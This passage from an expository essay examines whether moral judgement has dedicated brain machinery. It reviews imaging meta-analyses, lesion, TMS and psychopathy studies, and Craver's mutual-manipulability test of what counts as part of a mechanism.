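| dlPFC | Front, high and to the side | Working memory, reasoning and planning |
| Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC) | Front, high in the middle | Detecting conflict, self-control, thinking about other minds |
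| TPJ | Above and behind each ear | Working out what others believe and intend; shifting attention |
| Precuneus | Towards the back, in the middle | Remembering one's own past, thinking about oneself |
| Temporal pole | Front tip of the temporal lobe | Recognising familiar faces and places |
| Amygdala | Deep in the temporal lobe | Picking out what is important, good or threatening |

Ruth's ability to read intentions, which she also uses at poker, probably depends on her TPJ. The vmPFC is involved in more tasks than the table shows. *How does morality work in the brain*, a review of the field, adds following social norms and combining what someone intended with what actually happened. The vmPFC may do one very general thing that all these tasks need, or it may contain smaller parts that do different things.

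### Greene's vehicles and the prime numbers

Joshua Greene expects moral judgement to use parts of the brain that also do other things. In *The rise of moral cognition* (2015), he compared morality to the class of vehicles, which share a function but not a mechanism. A motorcycle and a sailing boat are both vehicles because they carry people, although the motorcycle is mechanically more like a lawnmower. Taking them apart wouldn't reveal a component that makes them vehicles, but that wouldn't show that vehicles don't exist. Greene thinks moral judgements likewise belong together because of what they do for people who live in groups.

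In *Where in the brain is morality? Everywhere and maybe nowhere*, Liane Young and James Dungan argue that morality is everywhere in the brain because moral judgement draws on emotion, reasoning and *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. They say it may also be nowhere, because nobody had found a brain region or system devoted only to morality. Greene and Young (2020) describe research on how the brain represents value and how those values change with factors such as knowledge of people's mental states, explicit rules, imagined distant events and social cues. People could use all of these in non-moral decisions too, such as choosing a birthday present for a friend.

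A commenter in the 2008 discussions of Yudkowsky's essays made the related point that a special class of outputs doesn't imply a special process, using prime numbers as an example. A calculator can show that 103 is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and getting a remainder each time. It uses the same division to split a restaurant bill, so an engineer who opened it would find no circuit just for prime numbers. Moral judgements could likewise be a distinctive set of conclusions that ordinary thinking produces.

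This argument shows that we can't infer that morality has its own machinery, but it doesn't show that morality has none. An engineer could build a chip that only tests for primes, and evolution could have done something similar with morality. In the vehicle analogy, an engine, a gearbox and wheels all have other uses, but the way a car connects them is typical of vehicles. Similarly, a brain might have no moral region but still have a pattern of connections that it uses mainly for moral judgement.

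### A common scale or a social brain?

Two hypotheses make the question easier to test. According to the *common-currency* hypothesis, the brain places every kind of option on a single scale of value, which lets a person compare money for herself with pain for a stranger. Ruth could therefore weigh Paul's friendship against the cyclist's hip, just as she can weigh a holiday against a new sofa. According to the *social-brain* hypothesis, living in groups shaped specialised circuits for dealing with other people, and moral choices rely on those circuits.

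Decety and colleagues favour the common scale, at least as a description of where the brain represents values. They accept that moral values differ in concept from other values and that people resist trading them for money, but they report that the neural representations largely overlap. The vmPFC and the ventral striatum, a reward area deep in the brain, respond to praise as well as to food and water. In one experiment they describe, devout Danish Christians prayed silently in a scanner, and the reward circuit became active only in those who prayed regularly. People can evidently learn to value almost anything, but that doesn't yet show that they weigh everything on one scale. The same brain areas could represent different kinds of value without converting them to a common measure.

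Anatomy and brain scans both provide evidence for the social-brain hypothesis. Zhu and colleagues cite studies in which the size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, correlated with social features of the environment but not with other features. Other studies they cite found that rewards to oneself and rewards to others involve separate parts of the prefrontal cortex.

The two hypotheses could both be true, because social circuits might work out what an action means for other people and then pass the result to a common scale. Neither hypothesis involves a circuit used only for morality. On the social-brain hypothesis, people judge Paul using circuits they also use for gossip and flirting.

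### Dilemmas and plain wrongs

Single imaging studies are small, so researchers pool them. Fu and colleagues started with 712 articles and kept 50. In 22 of these, 713 people considered dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several. In the other 28, 755 people judged cases without competing principles, such as someone who kills for money. The pooling method, activation likelihood estimation, starts with the coordinates of the peaks of activity that each study reported. Because the true location of each peak is uncertain, the method replaces it with a small region of probable locations. It then tests whether the regions from different studies overlap more than they would if the peaks were scattered at random.

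Fu and colleagues list six regions that both kinds of task share: the dmPFC, the TPJ on both sides, the precuneus, the vmPFC, the orbitofrontal cortex and the right temporal pole. The last three are doubtful because they appear in the separate results for plain wrongs but not in those for dilemmas. They seem to be on the list because the researchers also pooled the two sets of studies. The first three are safer to treat as shared. Fu and colleagues also searched a large database of imaging studies for the terms that best matched the shared pattern. Of the four terms they selected, three were about understanding minds and the fourth was "moral".

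Plain wrongs produced more consistent activity than dilemmas in the vmPFC, the orbitofrontal cortex, the temporal pole and part of the precuneus, while dilemmas produced more consistent activity in the dmPFC and both TPJs. Fu and colleagues suggest that people judge plain wrongs more by quick feeling and dilemmas more by controlled thought, which resembles Greene's dual-process theory.

These differences are weaker evidence than the overlap, because the tasks differed in other ways. In 28 of the 30 dilemma comparisons, volunteers said what they themselves would do, while in 24 of the other 32 they judged somebody else. Dilemma studies mostly used non-moral dilemmas as their control, and the other studies mostly used neutral or language tasks. All the dilemmas were about bad things, but 13 of the other comparisons were about good ones. When Fu and colleagues compared negative cases only, no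 region was more active for dilemmas. They also used a lenient statistical threshold for the differences, without the correction they applied to the main results.

### Moral choices and gambles

Comparing moral judgement with other kinds of decision is a better test of whether morality has its own machinery. *Distinct neural networks of task engagement and choice response* (Ambrase, Müller and colleagues, 2024) pooled 149 studies with 3,625 participants who made moral, risky or ambiguous decisions. In a risky decision people know the odds, as on a wheel of fortune with marked segments, while in an ambiguous one they don't know them or have to learn them as they go.

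Across 48 experiments, moral decisions consistently activated the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the left temporoparietal junction, the precuneus and the right temporal pole. Risky and ambiguous decisions both activated the right anterior insula, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and part of the right prefrontal cortex. Researchers link the insula and cingulate regions to noticing what is important or uncertain. Activity for moral decisions did not overlap significantly with activity for risky or ambiguous ones.

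The control tasks may explain much of this seemingly strong evidence for separate machinery. Suppose a moral dilemma and a choice between two holidays both require a person to value the options and settle a conflict between them, but only the dilemma requires her to think about a victim. If we subtract her brain activity during the holiday choice from her activity during the dilemma, only the activity from thinking about the victim remains, even though she also valued options and settled a conflict during the dilemma.

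In 41 of the 48 moral experiments, the control task also involved making decisions. In 29 of the 51 experiments on risk and ambiguity, people in the control condition just rested, looked at a fixed point or pressed buttons as instructed. Researchers therefore subtracted brain activity common to all decisions much more often from the moral results than from the risk and ambiguity results. This could have produced two separate maps even if the brain uses the same circuit for every decision. Only seven moral experiments used a simple control, too few to analyse alone. Ambrase and colleagues say their results don't undermine the existence of a domain-general circuit.

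Ambrase and colleagues also compared brain activity when people made different choices, such as giving money away or keeping it. The 20 moral experiments showed no consistent pattern on their own. But when they were combined with gambling experiments, they contributed almost a third of the result in the caudate nuclei, which help to process rewards. This hints that people may value options in moral and gambling decisions in a similar way, and it comes from comparing choices rather than kinds of task.

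### Putting a moral judgement together

Pooled coordinates show where activity tends to occur but reveal little about what each region contributes. Hutcherson, Montaser-Kouhsari and colleagues (2015), in *Emotional and Utilitarian Appraisals of Moral Dilemmas Are Encoded in Separate Areas*, tried to find out by asking volunteers to rate the parts of a moral judgement separately. According to a summary from the medical publisher NEJM, 28 people rated actions on three scales: emotional (extremely appealing to extremely appalling), utilitarian (extremely beneficial to extremely costly) and overall (extremely appropriate to extremely inappropriate). The actions included terrible deeds, such as forcibly removing a child's organs, and very beneficial ones, such as saving other people.

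Emotional ratings correlated with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, the insula and the superior temporal gyrus, and utilitarian ratings with activity in the temporoparietal junction and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. Overall judgements correlated with activity in the front part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). Hutcherson and colleagues concluded that the brain makes the emotional and utilitarian appraisals separately and combines them in the vmPFC.

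If they are right, the vmPFC does for Ruth's moral judgement roughly what it does when she weighs the taste of a lunch against its price. That would suit the common-currency hypothesis, but Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, responded to an earlier study that also credited the region with integration by proposing that it regulates emotion instead. A hard dilemma calls for both integration and emotion regulation, since a person who decides to push the man off the footbridge has to weigh the lives and control her horror. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need cases in which the considerations are hard to combine but stir little feeling. If vmPFC activity still tracked the overall judgement in those cases, regulation would be a poor explanation.

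### Two questions about the same pictures

Zhu and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid comparing unlike tasks. They showed 53 students in Zurich 73 pictures of scenes such as robbery, domestic abuse, drinking and sport. The students rated how severe a moral violation each picture showed and how much of a grey frame it covered. The researchers had run seven pilot experiments and cut and edited pictures until severity and size were unrelated.

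In the scanner, each student saw 320 pairs of pictures and had three seconds to choose one from each pair. In some blocks, students chose the picture that showed the more severe violation, and in others, the one that covered more of the frame. The pictures and buttons were the same for both questions.

Zhu and colleagues measured how hard each choice was by its *conflict*. For a moral choice between pictures that the student had rated m₁ and m₂,

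conflict = 100% − |m₁ − m₂|

If Ruth had rated a robbery at 72 per cent and a drunken argument at 44 per cent, the conflict between them would be 72 per cent. If she had rated two pictures at 72 and 68 per cent, the conflict would be 96 per cent, and she would find that choice harder. The researchers calculated conflict over size in the same way from the areas of the pictures. Moral conflict made moral choices slower and less accurate but did not affect choices about size, and conflict over size affected only choices about size.

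The researchers counted a choice about size as accurate if the chosen picture really was larger. For moral choices, they used no outside standard and counted a choice as accurate if it matched the student's own earlier ratings. The experiment can therefore show whether students' moral choices were consistent, but not whether they were right about which act was worse.

To compare the procedures behind the choices, Zhu and colleagues used a *drift-diffusion model*. It treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total wanders between two thresholds, one for the correct picture and one for the other, and the person chooses when it reaches either. On average it moves towards the correct threshold at a speed called the drift rate, δ. In the version that fitted best,

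δ = kE

where E is the difference between the two pictures and k is how efficiently the person uses it. If she starts with no leaning either way, the standard form of the model gives the chance of a correct choice as

1 / (1 + e^(−αδ))

where α is the distance between the thresholds. A cautious person has a larger α and so takes longer and makes fewer mistakes. To take an invented value, if αk is 0.05, she chooses correctly about 55 per cent of the time when her ratings differ by 4 points and about 80 per cent of the time when they differ by 28.

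Zhu and colleagues tested four versions of the model, which differed in whether the drift rate depended on the difference between the pictures and whether the thresholds converged over time. The version with a variable drift rate and fixed thresholds fit the data best for both moral choices and choices about size. Students who were cautious in one task also tended to be cautious in the other (a correlation of 0.54), and the same was true of using evidence efficiently (0.45). The researchers fitted the model separately for each person and each task, so the fitting method didn't create these correlations.

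In the scans, activity in the rear part of the right TPJ, the dlPFC and the dmPFC rose with moral conflict. With conflict over size, activity rose in the visual areas at the back of the brain and fell in the left TPJ and the front part of the right TPJ. No region responded significantly to both. In a direct comparison, the rear right TPJ and the dlPFC responded more to moral conflict than to conflict over size, but the difference in the dmPFC was not significant. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the brain uses similar procedures for the two choices but carries them out in different places, as the social-brain hypothesis predicts.

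### How separate were the circuits?

The two tasks also shared a good deal of activity. In both, slower choices went with more activity in the middle of the cingulate cortex, the lateral prefrontal cortex, the insula and the precuneus. Zhu and colleagues linked this activity to general processes such as sustained attention and controlled for it statistically when they looked for effects of conflict. The correction doesn't seem to have produced the separate patterns, which also appeared when they analysed response time on its own. But they acknowledge that the shared activity may partly reflect the decision procedure common to both tasks. If so, the brain carries out some of that procedure in the same places for both tasks, and only the part that depends on the kind of conflict is separate.

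Finding no region that responded to both conflicts is weaker evidence than finding regions that responded differently to them, because a region's response to each conflict could be too modest to pass the statistical threshold. Zhu and colleagues suggest that analysing patterns across many points in the scan might still reveal shared mechanisms.

The experiment is also weak evidence against a common scale of value. The vmPFC and the striatum showed no clear response, but nobody had to give anything up. A student who decides that a robbery is worse than a drunken argument has ranked two photographs, whereas Ruth has to choose between a friend and a stranger. Zhu and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that most of the earlier studies that did find activity in the vmPFC asked people to trade moral norms against money.

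### Moral or merely social?

The more serious problem is that students can answer the question about size while ignoring the people in the pictures. To compare two violations, they have to see the people, work out what they are doing to each other and guess what they intend. The experiment separates moral choice from a simple visual choice, but any social question might have produced the same difference.

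Zhu and colleagues decided against social control tasks because they thought questions about a person's sex or race could set off moral thinking, since both can influence moral judgements. That is a good reason to avoid those two questions, but researchers could ask other social questions. For example, they could keep the same pictures and ask which pair of people know each other better. Participants would have to read the scene closely without needing to condemn anyone. If activity in the rear TPJ also rose when that choice was hard, it would reflect social understanding in general. If it didn't, the case for moral specialisation would be much stronger.

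Zhu and colleagues sometimes don't distinguish moral from social choices, as when they write of "moral (i.e., social) choices". The social-brain hypothesis allows this, but then their result doesn't contradict Young and Dungan, who already held that moral judgement uses the machinery for understanding other minds. This machinery is specialised compared with judging areas but general compared with judging wrongs, so whether it counts as domain-specific depends on the comparison.

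A few studies have used closer controls. In one of the experiments that Fu and colleagues pooled, Sommer and colleagues compared moral conflicts with social ones in 16 people and reported six peaks of activity. In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, Hopp and colleagues (2023) compared violations of moral foundations such as care, fairness and loyalty with breaches of convention. Their 64 participants showed more activity for the moral violations in areas that support theory of mind, which people use to understand each other. Perhaps a moral wrong gives people more reason to ask what someone intended than a breach of convention does.

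Hopp and colleagues also tested whether kinds of violation differ from one another. They used *decoding*, in which a computer learns from some scans which activity patterns go with which kinds of case, then classifies new scans. Each foundation had a distinguishable pattern spread across the cortex, and responses varied with participants' political views. These results count against the idea that the brain treats every wrong identically. They don't show that loyalty has a module, because decoding works whenever patterns differ, whatever the reason. Decoding might also distinguish scans of people reading about boats from scans of people reading about motorcycles, and that wouldn't show that the brain has a system for boats.

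### What imaging can establish at each of Marr's levels

Imaging gives its most direct evidence at the implementational level. Zhu and colleagues have good evidence that moral conflict and conflict over size affect different places in the brain. But different places can do the same work, just as a shop's separate tills for food and clothes both add up prices. Ambrase and colleagues note that a single region might also contain separate groups of neurons for different kinds of decision, too close together for fMRI to tell apart. So neither separate nor overlapping activity proves whether moral decisions use their own procedure or share one with other decisions.

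At the algorithmic level, scans help when rival procedures predict different brain activity. The order of that activity matters, and fMRI is too slow to show it well, but electrical recordings are faster. Decety and colleagues report studies in which seeing someone being harmed produced a response near the right TPJ after 62 milliseconds, in the amygdala within 200 milliseconds, and in the vmPFC later. This sequence would be hard to reconcile with a procedure that begins by calculating an overall value.

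Although the drift-diffusion model fits well, it explains only part of moral thinking. It describes how a person turns the difference between two severity ratings into a choice, but not how she arrived at the ratings. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied how people resolve a conflict, not how they combine intention, outcome, causation and responsibility into a view of how bad something is. One would expect moral judgement to differ from judging areas at that earlier step, which the experiment doesn't explain.

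Researchers often try to fill such gaps by *reverse inference*, which means concluding from activity in a region that a particular mental process took place. For example, they see activity in the TPJ and infer that the person was thinking about someone's intentions. This inference is weaker the more often the region is active for other reasons. Suppose a region is active in 80 per cent of moral tasks and 40 per cent of other tasks, and that one task in ten is moral. Of 1,000 tasks, 80 moral ones and 360 others would activate the region, so the chance that a task is moral when the region is active is 80 out of 440, or about 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the TPJ does present this problem. Hutcherson and colleagues found it active in proportion to utilitarian ratings, and Zhu and colleagues found it active when one picture was clearly larger than another. Large databases can improve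 the estimate by showing how often a region is active in other tasks. Fu and colleagues used two of them, but still warn that direct tests must confirm what the regions in their results do.

At the computational level, Chappell's objection applies to imaging, because the same scan would fit both the view that Ruth was weighing harm against loyalty and the view that loyalty interfered with an impartial judgement. Even a region that was active only during moral judgement wouldn't show which view is right, because it might be where her attachment to Paul sways her judgement.

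## When does a brain process count as part of morality rather than a condition for it?

A brain process isn't part of a person's morality just because her judgement depends on it. If the blood supply to Ruth's brain failed for ten seconds, she would faint and stop thinking about Paul. She also has to be awake to judge him, and she needs language to follow the police appeal. Nobody calls these three things morality, even though her judgement depends on them more than on loyalty, since without them she would reach no judgement at all.

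Philosophers of science distinguish two ways a process can matter to a capacity. It makes a *constitutive contribution* if it is part of the capacity, and a *causal contribution* if the capacity needs it or if it affects the capacity from outside. For example, a toaster's heating element is part of how it toasts, while the power station makes a causal contribution by supplying the electricity the toaster needs.

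Brain scans alone can't show whether a process is part of morality or a condition for it, because they only record what happens while someone makes a moral judgement. Researchers also need to know what happens to the judgement when the process changes. They learn this from people with brain damage, from magnetic stimulation and, less directly, from people whose brains developed differently.

### Craver's test

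In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test that he named *mutual manipulability*. A component belongs to a capacity if changing the component changes the capacity and engaging the capacity changes the component. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, set it out as three conditions that are jointly enough to show that a component is a part:

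1. The component is a physical part of the system that has the capacity.
2. Some change to what the component does changes how the system exercises the capacity.
3. Some change to how the system exercises the capacity changes what the component does.

Craver held that anything that fails both conditions 2 and 3 is not a part. If it passes only one of them, the test does not settle whether it is a part.

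The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head. Suppose a biologist thinks that a particular sensory neuron, ALML, is part of the mechanism for this response. She can disable the neuron, tap the worm's head and see whether the worm still reverses. She can also stimulate the neuron without touching the worm and see whether it reverses. Finally, she can tap the head and record whether the neuron fires as the worm backs up. If all three experiments suggest that the neuron is involved, she has good evidence that it is part of the mechanism.

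Craver used the test to exclude changes in blood flow, which fMRI measures. Blood flow to a brain region rises when the region works harder, so engaging a capacity changes blood flow. But Craver argued that preventing the rise would not stop a person from performing the task (quoted in Baumgartner and Casini, 2025, *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*), so the rise is a by-product.

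That deals with the rise in blood flow but not with the blood supply itself. Cutting off the supply ends all judgement, and judging changes the flow, so someone could still argue that the blood supply passes the test in both directions. Wakefulness raises the same difficulty. An anaesthetic would stop Ruth from judging Paul, and judging Paul might well keep her awake. A later version of the test deals with both cases, but most of the evidence about moral judgement predates it.

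### Damage to the vmPFC in adults

A brain injury can change what Ruth does about Paul in three ways that are easy to confuse. She might stop caring about the cyclist's hip, and so lose a value. She might still care but fail to register that Paul meant to get away, and so lose an input to her judgement. Or she might conclude that she ought to call the police but not do it, because her judgement no longer leads to action.

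Accounts of this research usually begin with Phineas Gage, a railway worker in Vermont. In 1848 an explosion drove a three-foot iron rod through his head, and he reportedly became impulsive and vulgar. May and colleagues warn that little reliable evidence about him survives. In the 1990s, the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied better-documented patients with damage to the vmPFC. These patients did well on standard tests of reasoning, including moral reasoning, but ran their lives badly. They chose poorly in a gambling game designed to resemble real decisions, and physical measures suggested that they lacked the feelings that steer other people away from bad options.

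The patients' problem seems to affect judgement itself, not just the link from judgement to action. May and colleagues give the example of a patient who knows that it's rude to discuss gory injuries at dinner but can't tell whether that rules out his hilarious hiking story. The problem isn't specifically moral, because the same patients also have weaker emotional responses when they choose a restaurant.

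Later experiments found that the patients' judgements had changed too. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested six people with vmPFC damage on dilemmas like the footbridge case. Greene (2014), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, reports that such patients make up to five times as many utilitarian judgements as other people in these dilemmas. The size of the effect is uncertain because so few patients were tested, and five times is only the top of the range. Patients with vmPFC damage also judge failed attempts to harm someone less harshly than other people do.

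These patients evidently still believe that harming people is wrong. In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues asked people with vmPFC damage about breaking moral rules for selfish gain, and those injured as adults rejected it as firmly as anyone else. A weakened input explains their judgments better than a loss of values. They know that pushing a man off a bridge is horrible, but the horror has little influence on their decision. Together with their trouble running their own lives, this suggests that adult vmPFC damage weakens both an input and a link to action.

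Greene reports that patients with vmPFC damage are also more willing to sacrifice a relative for the greater good, such as a sister to save five strangers. Whether the injury removed a value or a bias depends on what one thinks of loyalty, as in the case of Ruth's loyalty to Paul.

### Damage in childhood

Damage to the same region early in life has worse effects. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been injured before they were 16 months old. Both made reckless decisions, as people injured in adulthood do, but they also reasoned poorly about moral questions, which people injured in adulthood did not. Greene describes people with such early injuries as likely to become deceitful, aggressive and strikingly lacking in empathy.

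The earlier evidence came from only two people, but Taber-Thomas and colleagues found a similar contrast in a larger group. People injured during childhood were more willing than others to approve of breaking a moral rule, or physically hurting someone, for their own benefit. In this case "lost value" is about right, although they probably never acquired the value.

Adults who lose the vmPFC mostly keep their concern for others, which suggests that the region doesn't hold that concern. It may instead help children learn it, perhaps by connecting what they do with how bad it feels to have hurt someone. Adults might then keep the concern without the region. If so, the vmPFC would help cause people to acquire moral values, whatever part it also plays in using them. The lesion studies don't rule out the alternative that the adult brain stores the concern in several places, so that losing one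 leaves enough behind.

### Reading and weighing intentions

If Paul had swerved at the cyclist on purpose and missed, most people would condemn him for what he intended, although nobody was hurt. Liane Young and colleagues (2010) tested whether using what we know about someone's intention in this way depends on the TPJ. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head briefly disrupts activity in the cortex beneath it. In two small experiments, people judged failed attempts to harm less harshly after stimulation of the right TPJ than after stimulation elsewhere. Greene compares this pattern to a young child's "no harm, no foul" reasoning.

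The finding is good causal evidence because the participants were healthy and the researchers chose where and when to cause the disruption. It suggests that participants lost an input to their moral judgment, since they still objected to harm but gave less weight to the intentions of the person in the story. Imaging provides evidence in the other direction, as the TPJ is especially active when people consider attempted harms. May and colleagues also describe a study that used activity patterns there to predict how differently individuals would judge accidental and intentional harm.

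Split-brain patients show a similar change. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Michael Miller and colleagues (2010) tested three patients with a complete cut, three with a partial one and 22 other people. All six patients judged mainly by what happened and largely ignored what the person in the story believed. One explanation is that the right half of the brain plays a large part in representing beliefs, while the left half usually controls speech, so information about beliefs doesn't affect the spoken verdict.

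Split-brain patients also invent reasons. In a classic experiment, a snowy house was shown to one half of a patient's brain and a chicken claw to the other. He picked out pictures of a shovel and a chicken's head, then explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. May and colleagues report that these patients invent explanations for their moral judgements as well. Their explanations are therefore poor evidence about which values they have kept.

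The corpus callosum seems to pass Craver's test, because cutting it changes moral judgement and judging presumably sends signals through it. If so, it is part of the mechanism of moral judgement, but it is not itself a moral value. When we ask which processes count as a person's morality, we usually mean something narrower than all the parts of that mechanism.

Joseph Moran and colleagues (2011) found a related pattern in autistic adults, who judged accidental harms more severely than other people did but judged failed attempts similarly. Yet the same adults did as well as the comparison group on a standard task about false beliefs. They could work out what someone believed when asked directly, so Moran and colleagues concluded that they had trouble integrating this information into a moral judgement.

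It is plausible that people who judge accidents harshly have trouble integrating intentions, but their judgments might instead reflect their values. For example, someone might think that a driver who kills a child owes a great deal even if he couldn't have braked in time. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could point out the innocent intention and ask whether it should have made a difference. People who revise their verdicts probably overlooked it. Those who stand by them may just disagree with the comparison group about how much a good intention excuses.

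### Psychopathy and rules

People with psychopathy are callous, manipulative and largely without remorse. Greene describes experiments in which they responded normally to a threatening picture, such as a shark's open mouth, but more weakly than other people to one of a crying child. Their amygdala also tends to respond weakly to fearful faces and to pictures of moral violations. Some theorists conclude that people with psychopathy lack the emotions that teach most children to care about other people's pain.

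In 1995 James Blair tested whether people with psychopathy distinguish moral rules from conventions. Most people, including young children, think a teacher can make it acceptable to talk out of turn but not to hit someone. Blair compared ten people with psychopathy with ten other detained offenders and found that the psychopathic group did not make this distinction. They treated conventions as if no authority could change them, though Blair had expected them to treat hitting as a mere convention. He suspected that they wanted to look reformed.

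Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove that motive in 2012. They gave 109 prisoners a forced choice between the two kinds of wrong, so that nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. Prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. These mixed results explain why Greene presents the study as a challenge to Blair, while May and colleagues cite it as evidence that *some* psychopathic prisoners have difficulty with the distinction. Both descriptions are accurate. The study deserves more weight than Blair's original because of its sample size and better design.

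Many people with psychopathy, then, probably know which acts are moral wrongs, but they may not judge those acts wrong the way Ruth would. A prisoner could sort moral rules from conventions correctly without accepting any of them. If he says "hitting is wrong" and means only that other people object to it, he lacks the value, but if he means it sincerely and is unmoved, he lacks the link to action. The weak response to a crying child fits the first reading better, but philosophers disagree about whether a person could sincerely judge an act wrong and feel nothing against it. Psychopathy also develops over years and affects much of the brain, so it is very different from switching off one component.

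### Brain injuries followed by crime

Ryan Darby and colleagues, in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (2018), found 17 people who clearly began committing crimes only after a brain injury. No single region was damaged in all of them. The researchers applied *lesion-network mapping*, which uses scans of healthy people to find the regions whose activity normally rises and falls with that of the injured area. All 17 injured areas were connected to the same network, which included regions that other studies link with morality, valuing and understanding minds. The result held in 23 other cases where the order of injury and crime was less certain.

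Because the method uses healthy people's brain connections, it shows where an injury would probably have had effects, not what changed in these patients. The researchers also started from people who had committed crimes. Most people with brain injuries never commit crimes, and we would need to know how many of them have damage connected to the same network.

For our purposes, the bigger gap is that nobody had systematically compared what these patients judged to be wrong before and after their injuries. We can't infer those judgments from a theft alone. A man who starts shoplifting after a stroke may no longer think that stealing matters, may not have noticed that the shopkeeper minded, or may think that stealing is wrong but be unable to stop himself. His criminal record would look the same in each case. Researchers could learn more by asking him about other people's thefts as well as his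 own.

### Can anyone change the whole and leave the parts alone?

Critics of Craver's test object to its third condition. Craver took his idea of an experiment from the philosopher James Woodward, who held that to test whether one thing affects another, an experimenter must change the first without affecting the second in some other way. For example, lowering the air pressure is a bad way to test whether barometers cause storms, because it moves the needle and brings on the storm separately.

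When the biologist taps the worm to make it reverse, she also makes the neuron fire. She can't avoid this, because the neuron's firing is part of the reversal. The neuron fires because of the tap, not because of the reversal as a whole. The philosopher David Lewis made the underlying point about speech when he noted that speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause someone to speak its first half. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter concluded in 2016 that the experiment Craver required is impossible. His two directions therefore don't provide independent evidence of the kind he had described.

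Romero, in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015), had already proposed accepting "fat-handed" interventions, which change several things at once. On this view, the tap changes both the whole and the part, and neither has to cause the other. This removes the contradiction but leaves the third condition weak by itself. Blood flow also changes when someone engages a capacity, so only the experiments on the component can distinguish a part from a by-product.

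Craver and colleagues' own reply is to stop treating the capacity as something above its parts and to treat it as a process with a beginning and an end. For the worm, it begins with the tap and ends with the backward movement. A component is a part if it lies causally between the two. Four results are enough to establish this:

- When researchers start the process but block the component, the ending changes or fails to occur.
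- When they stimulate the component, the ending occurs.
- When they start the process and the ending occurs, the component is active.
- The activity that they blocked or stimulated is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as the activity that they recorded.

The last condition, called *matching*, rules out the blood supply. Judging Paul slightly raises the flow to some regions, whereas only a severe drop ends the judgement, so the two changes fall in different ranges. Matching also rules out Ruth's wakefulness, because an anaesthetic lowers her alertness far below any level that worrying about Paul could produce.

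Matching also shows how incomplete the evidence about moral judgement is. The TPJ has the best case of any region described here, because disrupting it changes verdicts and considering an attempted harm activates it. But disrupting the TPJ with a magnetic coil isn't the opposite of activating it with a story about attempted murder, and the experiments didn't make anyone condemn a person by reproducing the TPJ's natural pattern of activity. The TPJ may still be a part of moral judgement, because Craver and colleagues offer their conditions only as sufficient and point out that real parts can fail them. Removing one kidney may change nothing because the other takes over, and a brain may have spare capacity too.

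Baumgartner and Casini argue that the revised test can only confirm that something is a part, so it can't exclude by-products, which was one of Craver's original aims. They also object that it turns parts into ordinary links in a causal chain. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* agrees that the revision reduces being a part to being an intermediate cause, but accepts that it avoids the earlier contradiction. The debate continues in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, where Kistler (2025) examines two proposed replacements for the original test.

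They also describe a case that would wrongly pass the revised test. In a version adapted to moral judgement, a brain region responds to stories about harm only when people are rested, and influences their verdicts only when they are tired. One laboratory scans rested volunteers and sees the region respond. Another stimulates or blocks it in tired volunteers and changes their verdicts. The region meets every condition of the test, yet information about the harm never passes through it to the verdict in anyone. This matters because moral neuroscientists usually scan healthy students and get their lesion evidence from patients. To rule out such a case, they would have to run both kinds of experiment in the same people under the same conditions.

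Losing the special relation between wholes and parts matters little here. If researchers could reliably find what lies between hearing about Paul and condemning him, most of them would be content to call it a causal chain. Components that don't change at all are a more serious problem. Craver and colleagues count a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the pedal spindle turns, as part of the drive train, although pedalling does nothing to it. Baumgartner and Casini reply that gravity and the friction of the road are just as necessary and just as unaffected by pedalling. The obvious way to keep the bracket and leave out gravity is to say that the bracket belongs to the bicycle, but the revised test no longer refers to any object like the bicycle. We would likewise have to know already what the mechanism is to decide whether steady background chemistry in Ruth's brain is more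 like the bracket or more like gravity.

### Different descriptions admit different parts

Craver and colleagues say that a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something. A worm has mechanisms for particular behaviours, such as reversing and feeding, but there is no mechanism of the worm as a whole. Biologists seldom argue about what reversing is, because they can watch it happen. "Moral judgement" is less definite, and where we say it begins and ends affects which parts we find in its mechanism.

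| Capacity | It begins with | It ends with | Effect on the list of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a story | The words on a page | A stated verdict | Language and reading intentions are both parts |
| Evaluating known facts | Knowing who did what, and why | A stated verdict | Language and reading intentions mostly come before the process, and only their later uses could be parts |
| Acting morally | A real situation | What the person does | The everyday decision-making that vmPFC damage disrupts is a part, even in someone whose verdicts are normal |
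| Learning right from wrong | A child's experience | An adult's values | What the vmPFC does in childhood is a part |

None of these descriptions is wrong. A psychologist who studies juries has good reason to choose the first, and a probation officer may care more about the third. But two researchers who use different descriptions can run the same experiment on the TPJ, agree about what the brain is doing, and still disagree about whether the TPJ is part of moral judgement.

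A debate about thinking in general shows how hard it is to avoid this problem by experiment. In the 1990s Dana Ballard and colleagues had people copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. Instead of memorising a block's colour and position together, people usually looked back at the pattern a second time, and they did worse when they had to keep their eyes still. Engaging in the task changes people's eye movements, and restricting their eye movements changes how well they do the task. Baumgartner and Wilutzky argue in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?* that this two-way test can't settle whether the eye movements are part of thinking, because anyone who applies it must already have defined the phenomenon and its boundaries. They think experiments can rule a process out, but including one also depends on whether doing so makes for a simple, coherent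 and powerful explanation.

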